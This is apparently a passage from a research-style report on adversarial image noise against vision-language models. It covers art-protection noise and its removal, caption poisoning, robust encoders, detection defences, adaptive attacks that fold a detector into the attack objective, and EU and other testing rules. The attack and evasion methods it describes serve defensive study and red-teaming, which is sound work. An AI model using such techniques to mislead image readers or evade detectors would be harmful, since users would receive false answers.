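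By 2026, removing the protective noise no longer required a special tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". For protection against style imitation, they tested Mist, a tool similar to Glaze, but not Glaze or Nightshade. In one test, they fine-tuned a generator on 19 protected Van Gogh paintings, and a classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the generated pictures. When they fine-tuned on paintings first cleaned by the editing model FLUX, the share rose to 74.6%. But Van Gogh was the top guess for only 4.1%, and the researchers give no figure for unprotected paintings, so it is hard to judge how complete the imitation was.

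They also asked people to compare generated pictures of cats, and report that LightShed failed to remove Mist's noise. Participants clearly preferred pictures based on unprotected photographs to those based on photographs cleaned with LightShed. But they saw no significant difference between the unprotected versions and those with Mist's noise left in. If Mist's noise had no visible effect in this test, the comparison is weak evidence of how well LightShed removed it. Participants may have liked the cleaned versions less because LightShed damaged the photographs.

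### Should artists use such noise?

Artists have few other ways to protect their work. The Glaze study surveyed 1,207 people, mostly professional artists. Over 95% of the artists posted their work online, and many depend on this to find customers. Lawsuits take years, and a developer can ignore a request not to use a picture. According to the LightShed website, people have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times.

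Critics mainly object that the tools give artists a false sense of security. The developers answer on the Glaze website that most artists know this is an ongoing battle and will treat their pictures again when a better version appears. Treating a picture again can help only with copies that haven't been downloaded yet. Pleimling and colleagues point out that the defender has only one chance to protect a picture.

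This objection is stronger against Glaze than against Nightshade. An artist who uses Glaze needs the noise to keep working, because a single successful imitator can publish a model of the artist's style. Nightshade's developers propose it as a deterrent, so it only has to make unauthorised pictures more expensive to use than licensed ones. Even if a detector found every altered picture, Nightshade could still serve its purpose if developers discarded those pictures, because the artists want them kept out of training. LightShed undermines the deterrent because it can also remove the noise at little expense.

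Wu and colleagues are developing a similar tool for artists, called Hemlock, based on adversarial mislabelling. A further objection to this tool is that it could mislead people who had no part in collecting the training data. A blind person who uses a captioning model to describe a web page could be told that a protected picture of a statue shows a cat. People who use a corrupted generator would also get wrong images.

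### Finding the cause after the damage is done

The main difficulty for a tester is that the noise is in the training pictures, while the false output comes from the generator. Developers may collect and caption those pictures months before they release the generator. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) classes this as an indirect attack through a compromised captioning model, but the attacker doesn't change that model, so it still describes ordinary pictures correctly and would pass an ordinary test.

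Testing the generator can reveal the effect of false captions if the test includes the affected concept. Suppose a tester requests ten drawings of each concept and investigates any concept with four or more wrong drawings. In the experiments, 9% of drawings were wrong without an attack. At that rate, fewer than 1% of uncorrupted concepts would reach the threshold by chance. With 25 mislabelled pictures, 58% of drawings were wrong, so about 93% of corrupted concepts would reach it. These estimates assume that errors are independent and that all concepts are equally easy to draw. Running the same prompts on the previous version of the generator would help identify concepts that have always been difficult.

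A generator could draw cats badly because it was trained on too few of them, because the captions were careless, or because somebody attacked the captioning model. The tester can't tell which from the drawings alone and needs the training pairs. Checking millions of captions by hand is impractical, but a person can check the ones that mention a single suspicious concept, and will easily spot a statue captioned as a cat. If 5% of these pairs are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one false pair (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

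A second captioning model could search the rest, preferably one whose image encoder is quite different from the first model's. CogVLM, whose encoder differed most from those used to compute the noise, resisted the transferred attack far better than LLaVA and BLIP-3.

The developer can do this only if it has kept the pictures, their web addresses, the captions and the version of the model that wrote them. A company that licenses the finished generator usually has none of these. It can find incorrect images the generator produces, but it has to ask the supplier to look for the cause.

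## Image encoders trained to resist noise

Many attacks on pictures work by changing the image encoder's output, so one remedy is an encoder trained to resist noise. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared several such encoders in LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023. The best ones kept about half or more of their accuracy under attacks that reduced an ordinary encoder's accuracy to zero, but they were worse than the ordinary encoder at reading small print and describing foggy pictures.

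### Training against the worst noise

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on a set of examples. Adversarial training first alters each example to make the error as large as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce that larger error:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ; x + δ, p, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the picture, p for the question, y for the correct answer and L for the model's error. The inner problem is the attacker's task of finding the noise that maximizes L, which the developer solves approximately with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The outer problem is ordinary training on the noisy pictures. Because the weights keep changing, the developer has to compute new noise for every batch of examples.

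For a linear model, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst noise shifts the score by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the earlier example, with 150,528 weights of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shift was 47. A model that used only 1,000 pixel values, with weights of 0.1, would give ordinary pictures scores of about the same size, but the worst noise could shift them by only 3.1. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong cues over many faint ones.

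### The encoders compared

LLaVA's standard encoder is CLIP, and attackers also use CLIP's public versions as surrogates. FARE, a method from 2024, retrains CLIP on noisy pictures but keeps its output close to the original's, so a developer can swap the new encoder into a finished product without retraining the rest. Malik and colleagues argue that preserving this compatibility limits how robust the encoder can become.

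The AdvXL encoders do not have that restriction. Their developers trained them adversarially from the start on a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as LLaVA's usual encoder. AdvXL-G is larger and had further adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. ViT-B/16 is a smaller encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone.

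The table gives average accuracy on four collections of questions about pictures, with 500 pictures from each. The attacker had white-box access to the complete model and counted any wrong answer as a success. The last column gives accuracy under a stronger attack, which tries several reference answers and then attacks the most resistant pictures again with more precise arithmetic.

| Encoder in LLaVA | No noise | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
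|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.5% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 36.6% | 26.1% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 45.8% | 35.2% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, rest of model also trained adversarially | 49.4% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

Results for captions were similar. Malik and colleagues scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The stronger attack reduced the score from 100.3 to 1.1 with ordinary CLIP, from 87.6 to 13.0 with FARE and from 96.1 to 41.6 with AdvXLCLIP-L.

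Adversarial training reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, since even the most robust model in the table lost about two-fifths of its accuracy. Weak tests can also make a model look more robust than it is. In the last two columns, which use the same noise limit, FARE's accuracy was 25.9% under the weaker attack and 14.2% under the stronger one.

The researchers conclude that training on captioned pictures matters more than scale alone. Their comparison can't fully separate the two, because ViT-B/16, the only encoder never trained on captions, is also smaller and was trained on far less data. Better evidence is that AdvXL-G did worse than the smaller AdvXLCLIP-L after its extra training on ImageNet.

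The researchers tested attacks that aim at a chosen sentence on 25 pictures, with 10,000 steps per attempt. They used three sentences: a web link, a request to reset a password and an insult. Nearly all attempts succeeded against ordinary CLIP, and most succeeded against FARE at 8/255, while AdvXLCLIP-L largely resisted. None of the sentences describes a picture, so the test doesn't show how well these encoders resist a believable falsehood, such as an ambulance in place of a tank.

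### What robustness costs

AdvXLCLIP-L lowered LLaVA's accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than three percentage points on average, but the loss was uneven. On questions that require reading text in a picture, accuracy was 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 22.6% with AdvXL-G. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, nearly matched ordinary CLIP at 42.3%. Legible text was the main obstacle to the ETH Zurich attack on commercial chatbots, so an encoder that recognizes text poorly could lose some of that protection even as it gains resistance to noise.

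Fog and low contrast lowered the caption score much more. The researchers added simulated disturbances at five levels of severity and measured how far the score fell from the mildest level to the most severe.

| Disturbance | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

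Malik and colleagues stress that their encoders usually did better than FARE, but for fog and contrast the comparison with ordinary CLIP matters more. Adversarial training probably makes foggy pictures harder for an encoder because it teaches the encoder to ignore small differences in brightness, which are all that remain in fog. A company that wants a robust encoder for a vehicle or an outdoor camera should test it in bad weather before using it.

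The training also affected ordinary hallucination. The POPE test asks whether a named object is in an unaltered picture, and its F1 score penalises both invented and overlooked objects. Ordinary CLIP scored 86.4, AdvXLCLIP-L 83.4 and FARE 77.1. Training the rest of the model adversarially raised AdvXLCLIP-L's score to 84.8. The researchers take this as a sign that robust training improves the model's grasp of what is in a picture, but every robust encoder still scored below the ordinary one. (POPE has an "adversarial" part, but it contains no noise. It asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.)

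Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. The researchers used three steps per example, so with the final update each example takes about four such pairs of passes instead of one. A single step would take less computing, but it raised accuracy under the stronger attack only from 25.9% to 27.3%, while three steps raised it to 30.2%. Five steps did no better than three. The encoder's original training on web data takes the most computing, but the AdvXL encoders are public, so a developer who uses one only has to retrain the connecting layer and the language model.

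### A weak encoder spoils the rest

Malik and colleagues kept ordinary CLIP as the encoder and adversarially trained only the connecting layer and language model. The model did worse than with no adversarial training, as accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5% and the stronger attack still reduced it to zero. They conclude that adversarial training of the whole model needs to start from a robust encoder. But the encoder's weights stayed fixed in this experiment, so it supports the narrower claim that training the later parts of a model can't compensate for an encoder that is vulnerable to noise.

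Adding a robust encoder beside the ordinary one doesn't work either. At 4/255, the caption score on the COCO photographs was 93.2 with AdvXL-G, 12.4 with ordinary CLIP and 18.1 with both. The language model receives the output of both encoders, so an attacker only has to corrupt the weaker one. But on POPE the pair scored 86.3, almost as high as ordinary CLIP and well above AdvXL-G's 82.4. A company that chose its encoders by accuracy and hallucination on unaltered pictures would therefore pick the pair and lose nearly all of AdvXL-G's robustness.

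A robust encoder offers more protection against noise computed on a different model. At 8/255, noise computed on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP reduced that model's caption score to 2.0 but left the FARE version at 114.1, close to its normal 117.9. Noise computed on the FARE version reduced the ordinary version's score from 126.5 to 44.9. Switching to a robust encoder would probably protect a company from noise made with ordinary CLIP models, until attackers added robust encoders to their surrogate models.

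### Checking the answer with other models

Retraining requires access to the model's internals, but *ORCA* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2025) describes a method that does not. A language model sends the user's question to the chatbot and to three smaller vision models, including one that only detects objects. If their answers differ, it requests details, such as the colour of a disputed object, and sends new questions to all four, for up to three rounds. The language model receives only their written answers, not the picture.

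The researchers tested three older chat models on 900 POPE questions each, with and without noise. The noise came from two existing attacks, AttackVLM (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) and Adversarial Illusions, which matches embeddings on a public encoder. Each cell gives the model's accuracy without ORCA, then with it.

| Model | No noise | Adversarial Illusions | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 52.1% → 92.3% | 50.4% → 85.0% | 50.3% → 87.0% |
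| MiniGPT-4 | 72.3% → 93.0% | 62.3% → 84.6% | 66.2% → 86.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 87.3% → 93.0% | 79.4% → 79.8% | 83.0% → 83.7% |

The average gain under attack is 19.1 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 20.11, but that figure averages all nine cells, including the three without noise.

Most of this gain doesn't come from resistance to noise. Half of the right answers on POPE are "yes", and mPLUG-Owl scored close to 50% even on unaltered pictures because it answered "yes" to almost every question. ORCA improved mPLUG-Owl's accuracy mainly by relying on better models. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the strongest of the three, ORCA raised the score by less than one point under either attack. Adversarial Illusions lowered that model's score by 7.9 points without ORCA and 13.2 points with it, presumably because the noise also misled some of the other vision models.

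In a separate test with captions for 50 pictures, ORCA cut the share of MiniGPT-4's captions that mentioned a nonexistent object, from 74% to 38% under the Adversarial Illusions attack. But the share had been 84% without any noise, so this test hardly measures the attack's effect. ORCA also took about 33 times as long as the chatbot alone, although Yu and colleagues had not optimised it for speed.

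### Flagging answers by the model's uncertainty

An approach that takes much less computation is to measure how uncertain the model is and hold back doubtful answers. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, separate two kinds of uncertainty: conflict, when the model has strong evidence both for and against an answer, and ignorance, when it has little evidence either way.

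They illustrate conflict with two observers of a light bulb. One puts 0.6 of their belief on "on" and 0.2 on "off", and leaves 0.2 undecided. The other puts 0.1 on "on" and 0.8 on "off", and leaves 0.1 undecided. The conflict is the total weight on contradictory pairs:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

In a vision-language model, the method treats the internal numbers computed just before the model chooses each word as the observers. It calculates how strongly each number counts for or against each possible word, combines this evidence, and averages the result over the answer. The method needs no training, and measuring conflict adds only about 1% to the model's response time. But it needs access to the internal numbers, so customers of a closed service can't use it.

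Huang and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores would give 0.5. On pictures with adversarial noise, the average AUROC over four open models was 0.836 for conflict and 0.861 for ignorance, compared with 0.717 for the best existing method. For ignorance, the AUROC was 0.999 on one model but only 0.702 on InternVL2.5, where a simple entropy measure did about as well (0.701).

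These scores measure how well the method ranks right and wrong answers about altered pictures, not how well it tells altered pictures from ordinary ones. False alarms would be a problem if it were used for that. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is altered, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 pictures, it would flag 80 altered and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged pictures would be altered.

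### Why a defence has to face an adaptive attack

Researchers came to insist on adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence, after a series of failures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images and defeated all ten, mostly by adding the detector to the attacker's calculation. The attacker then minimises

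D(F(x + δ), t) + λ · U(x + δ)

where U is the detector's suspicion and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for example with random changes to the picture or a step that has no gradient. This stopped the standard attacks from finding noise that misled the model, but such noise still existed. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, by averaging over the randomness or replacing the step that had no gradient with a smooth approximation. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that didn't rely on making the gradient useless.

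Adversarially trained encoders come closest to meeting this standard today. They have no hidden or random step. Malik and colleagues attacked the complete model with its own gradients and found similar results with other attack formulas. But their main attacks targeted the words of the answer. On Qwen3-VL, an attack of that kind was far less effective than TokRA, which targets the visual tokens directly, so a TokRA-style attack on the AdvXL encoders would be a useful further test.

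The same study found that adding random noise to a picture just before an ordinary CLIP encoder processes it raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust encoders. Adversarial noise seems to depend on a delicate arrangement of pixels that random noise disturbs. The benefit remained when the attacker averaged over many random versions, but the researchers state that the defence doesn't hold against a fully adaptive attacker with white-box access.

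ORCA has been tested only against noise computed on other models, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on it may exist. An adaptive attacker would compute noise that makes all four vision models give the same false answer. The uncertainty measure has been tested against two attacks, both older than the measure. Since conflict and ignorance are ordinary calculations on the model's internal numbers, an attacker with the weights could use them as U in the formula above. Embedding matching might evade them without extra effort, because a good match gives the model consistent evidence for the wrong picture.

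### Does more reasoning help?

In a test by Nie and colleagues, longer reasoning did not reliably help models resist the attack. Malik and colleagues warned LLaVA that the picture might be, or definitely was, adversarially altered. With ordinary CLIP, the warnings brought only marginal gains under the stronger attack. They helped somewhat more with a robust encoder, which suggests that a model needs some reliable visual information to use a warning.

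ORCA's results also suggest this. ORCA uses much more computation per answer, but the extra computation helped most when the other vision models had better information than the chatbot. When a model crops, enlarges or otherwise re-examines the picture, its encoder also gets new input, which could weaken noise computed for the original version. However, an attacker can prepare for such changes by averaging over them when computing the noise.

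### Measures outside the model

A camera can sign a photograph when it is taken. It computes a short code from the file and encrypts it with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. If someone later changes even one pixel, the check fails no matter how they computed the noise, so an adaptive attack has no advantage. The industry standard C2PA also allows editing programs to add signed records of their changes, because otherwise every crop or compression would break the link to the original.

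Signatures would suit news photographs best. A chatbot that receives a signed picture of a historic event could report that the file is unchanged since a named agency published it. But most pictures online have no signature, and many websites remove signatures, so a missing one is little reason for suspicion. Signing also doesn't help when the attacker is the legitimate source, because a seller who adds noise to a product photograph can validly sign the altered file.

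Chatbots could also begin each answer by naming what they have recognised, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Shoppers who read "this Rolex" beside a picture of a $50 watch might notice the error. This takes almost no extra work and helps against any attack, provided the user can recognise the object. People who ask whether a mushroom is edible usually can't tell a death cap from an oyster mushroom, so the name would only make the false answer more convincing.

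## What laws and standards require to be tested, and how often

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to test for attacks, but it doesn't prescribe robust encoders or any other particular defence against adversarial noise. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Whether the required tests would expose the weaknesses described so far depends on who must test, whether the tests must include adversarial inputs, whether false output counts as a harm, and when developers must test again.

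Most duties fall on the provider, whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A hospital, shop or weather service that only uses someone else's system is a deployer. The testing duties apply to providers of high-risk systems and, under separate rules, to providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

### High-risk systems

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under an EU product law listed in the Act's Annex I, as many medical devices do. Or its purpose may be a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or law enforcement. Shopping assistants, meeting-notes tools and image generators normally fall under neither annex, so most of the attacks described so far concern products outside these rules.

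*Article 15*, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 5 requires them to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the paragraph calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The paragraph also covers data poisoning, the manipulation of training data, so it would cover an attack with false captions if the resulting model were part of a high-risk system.

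Paragraph 5 applies even if the attacker only causes the system to make a mistake, so it clearly covers false output. The attacker doesn't have to extract forbidden content or take over the system.

It is less clear who counts as an unauthorised third party. A seller may upload product photographs to a web shop, and a patient may send a picture to a clinic. The paragraph covers noise in those pictures if the phrase means anyone who has no permission to manipulate the output, but not if it means only intruders. The first reading fits the text better, since attackers usually deliver adversarial examples through ordinary inputs.

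Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults that can occur without an attacker. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) compare these provisions with machine learning research, which also separates natural from adversarial causes of wrong output. A provider has to satisfy both paragraphs, and a measure that helps satisfy one can make it harder to satisfy the other, as with the robust encoders that performed poorly with fog.

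The duty to test comes from *Article 9*, on risk management (also in the Commission's online edition), not from Article 15 itself. Providers must test that a high-risk system complies with all the requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 15. They must do this before the system goes on the market or into service, and at other times during development "as appropriate". They must define the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. For instance, a provider could decide that no more than 5% of altered images may lead to a false description. The Act sets no such figure and no noise budget.

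After the system is on sale, the provider has to review and update its risk management regularly, but Article 9 sets no interval. Article 43 is more specific and requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the rules, after any "substantial modification". According to Recital 128, part of the explanatory text before the articles, this means a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change in the system's intended purpose. Replacing the image encoder would probably qualify, but the publication of a stronger attack would not, because the system itself stays the same. The regular review could take the new attack into account, but only if the provider is following the research.

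### Later dates and missing standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

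The Commission had proposed that the duties start conditionally instead of on fixed dates, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. (IVDs are medical tests on samples such as blood.) With fixed dates, the duties will apply whether or not the supporting documents are ready.

The most important of those documents are harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard on robustness could therefore specify how to test for an "appropriate level". The Omnibus gives the delay in the standards as a main reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Until the standards are available, each provider has to decide for itself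 what level of robustness is appropriate.

The Commission also has to publish guidelines for regulated products by 1 August 2027, and guidance on how to monitor systems after sale by 2 September 2027. The monitoring guidance matters for how often providers test, but it won't be binding. The original Act let the Commission impose a common template for monitoring plans, which could have included a schedule. The Omnibus replaced this with a voluntary template so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

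A grace period weakens the rules further for older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An image-reading system launched shortly before the deadline could remain on sale for years without the test that Article 9 requires. It might become easier to attack, since attacks improve while its encoder stays the same. Because a significant design change ends the grace period, a provider has a reason to put off replacing a weak encoder.

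High-risk systems that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that their declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The Omnibus moves the AI requirements for machinery into the EU's machinery law, and the Commission has to add them by 2 August 2028. That law would cover a factory robot that misses an object because of noise in its camera image.

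### The most capable general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2025. *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online text, covers models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026.

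Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", but doesn't say how often. Recital 114 adds that the evaluations are due in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that testers may be internal or external.

"Adversarial testing" covers more than adversarial noise, and a provider could do it entirely with jailbreaks. The tests must also aim to identify and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

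Altered images fit this definition badly. The weakness is in the image encoder, and small open models such as LLaVA have it too, so a provider could argue that it isn't specific to advanced capabilities. A false answer does more harm from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than from a research model, since one altered photograph on a social network could mislead everyone who asks the chatbot about it. But this depends on the model's reach, and the definition also requires a link to its capabilities.

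### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can use the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate that they comply with Article 55. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and those who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

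- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs

The fourth comes closest to false output. It concerns the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. An attacker who gets chatbots to call photographs of Auschwitz fake is trying to distort beliefs. However, the Code mainly describes models that are good at persuading or deceiving people, whereas adversarial noise produces false answers by making a model misread the image.

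Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. The Code's examples include risks from "false content", and its list of possible causes includes a tendency to hallucinate and a lack of reliable performance. A provider therefore has to consider false output, but if it concludes after an analysis that the risk isn't systemic, the Code doesn't require it to test the model with adversarial noise.

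If a provider treats such errors as a systemic risk, its evaluations have to cover the relevant media, so it can't test for noise in images and sound with text alone. Testers must be as skilled as the attackers they have in mind. Where appropriate, they also get access to the model's gradients, which they need for white-box attacks such as PGD. The Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, and it calls for large enough samples and control of confounding factors. The ETH Zurich test with historical photographs would probably not meet that standard, because it had no results for unaltered pictures.

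External evaluators must normally also take part, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the provider can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search. After release, the provider must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model. It must not take action against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it usually can't delay publication by more than 30 working days.

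The Code is the only one of these EU texts with fixed intervals:

| When | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Before the model goes on the market | Carry out a full risk assessment |
| At points the provider chooses, such as certain dates or stages of training | Run lighter evaluations, which can be automated |
| When there is reason to doubt the earlier assessment | Repeat the assessment and update the report to the EU's AI Office |
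| Every six months, for a provider's most capable models | Repeat the assessment and update the report |
| Every 12 months, or sooner if problems arise | Review the company's whole safety framework |

Providers can reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. They can also skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similar to one already found safe.

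But unlike Articles 9 and 43, the Code also requires a provider to update its report when outside developments seriously undermine its earlier evaluations or "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". A much stronger attack could trigger an update even if the model hasn't changed. The provider needs "reasonable grounds" to believe that its earlier conclusion no longer holds, so whether it updates the report depends largely on how closely it follows new research and how honestly it judges the results.

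Signing a code also gives a provider less legal certainty than following a harmonised standard would. The Omnibus states that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. A provider that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### Voluntary guidance in Britain and the United States

In January 2025, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* set out voluntary security requirements. The government intended it as the basis for a global standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). According to the code, AI needs its own requirements because it has risks that other software doesn't, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The code focuses on security, and false output matters mainly as a possible result of an attack.

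The US agency NIST covers adversarial inputs and false output in separate documents. Its taxonomy of attacks describes adversarial inputs in detail but leaves out inaccuracy that no attacker caused. Its generative AI profile (2024) lists false content as a separate risk, called "confabulation". NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends evaluating a system's security and testing regularly for safety risks, without setting an interval. All three documents are voluntary. A company could use the taxonomy to choose its attacks and the profile to decide which false answers to count, but it would have to combine the two itself.

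### A hospital assistant that misreads an altered image

Suppose a company builds an assistant on an open vision-language model and sells it to hospitals. Doctors upload a scan or photograph, and the assistant describes what the image shows. Somebody adds noise to a picture of a skin tumour before it reaches the hospital, and the assistant describes the tumour as a harmless mole. The doctor relies on the description and sends the patient home.

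If the company sells the assistant for diagnosis, the assistant is probably a medical device that needs an independent assessment, and therefore a high-risk system. Taylor Wessing confirms that the final version of the Omnibus kept medical devices directly under the high-risk rules, though an earlier proposal would have changed this. From 2 August 2028, the company would have to test the assistant before selling it. The hospital wouldn't have this duty unless it had developed the assistant itself.

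Whether that test has to include adversarial noise depends on the words "where appropriate" in Article 15. The company would find it hard to justify leaving it out here, because patients and other clinics send in pictures, and the encoder is public, so an attacker can compute the noise with white-box access. Leaving it out could be reasonable for a product that only receives images straight from the hospital's own scanners, over a network that outsiders can't reach.

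If the doctor uses an ordinary chatbot instead, the same misreading of the same picture may not fall under a testing duty. Whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its provider intends, so a chatbot that isn't offered for diagnosis isn't one. Its model may come under Article 55, but then the misread tumour matters only as part of a systemic risk.

| Text | Would it have required a test with altered images? | When would a new test be due? |
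|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes for the diagnostic product, but only from August 2028 and not during the grace period | After a substantial modification, with regular reviews in between |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Only if such errors are part of a systemic risk | No interval |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if a signatory treats such errors as a systemic risk | Usually every six months for the most capable models, or when earlier results no longer hold |
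| UK code and NIST documents | No, because they are voluntary | No binding interval |

In December 2026, no provision of the AI Act clearly requires the company to test this assistant with adversarial noise. EU medical device law has separate safety requirements that still apply. The Omnibus also lets the Commission exempt products from individual AI Act requirements if the laws specific to those products offer equal protection, so Article 15 might not apply to medical devices in its present form by 2028.

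An incident could still lead to an investigation. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice have to report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days. Their final report has to analyse the cause, including the inputs. Investigators can tell an attack from an ordinary mistake only if somebody has kept the exact image file, because a compressed copy or a printout may not contain the noise.

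### Are the duties too vague to check?

An auditor who finds that 20% of altered images mislead a system can't tell from the Act whether the system has failed. Article 15 uses the word "appropriate" six times in its five paragraphs and requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors. The provider is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55, and want standards and benchmarks to bring the legal terms closer to the concepts researchers use.

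A numerical limit alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a provider that could choose the attack could largely determine whether its model passed. Under a standard that allowed an attack success rate of at most 40%, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed with MPCAttack and failed with IAU-FOA in the tests by Jia and colleagues. Both attacks were tested with the same pictures and noise budget.

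Fixed tests go out of date, so prescribing the attack as well would not be a lasting remedy. If a standard had named MPCAttack, GPT-5.6 Sol would still pass after the stronger attack became public. Developers could also train their models to resist the prescribed noise without making them more robust in general. This is the best argument for flexible wording, since the EU can't amend a law every time researchers publish a better attack. Even the Code of Practice may change slowly. The experts who led its drafting suggested reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, but several groups published stronger attacks on commercial chatbots in 2026 alone.

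The Code avoids part of this problem by requiring evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond established best practice. The required attack can then become stronger without anyone amending the Code, but two competent testers may disagree about what the state of the art is.

A harmonised standard could combine the two approaches by fixing the test procedure but not the attack. It could require providers to use the strongest suitable attack published by a certain date, and to state the noise budget, number of attempts, rule for judging success and results for unaltered inputs. Article 9 already requires thresholds to be set in advance, so an auditor could at least check that the provider didn't choose them after seeing the results. The standard could also require retesting after a fixed period, even if the system hasn't changed.

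Choosing the strongest suitable attack would still take expert judgement. A provider could follow the procedure exactly and still miss a serious weakness if, for example, it tested Phi-3.5-Vision only with the encoder attack by Zini and colleagues, which may be poorly suited to that model. Auditors would therefore need either the expertise to question the choice of attack or enough access to the model to try another one.

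## A recurring test programme for a deployed assistant

No law prescribes which attacks a company should use to test an assistant that reads photographs, so the company has to choose them. It can learn a good deal from large developers, which regularly attack their own products. But their published tests mostly cover jailbreaks and prompt injections, so a company worried about false output has to add its own tests with adversarial noise.

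### What large developers test

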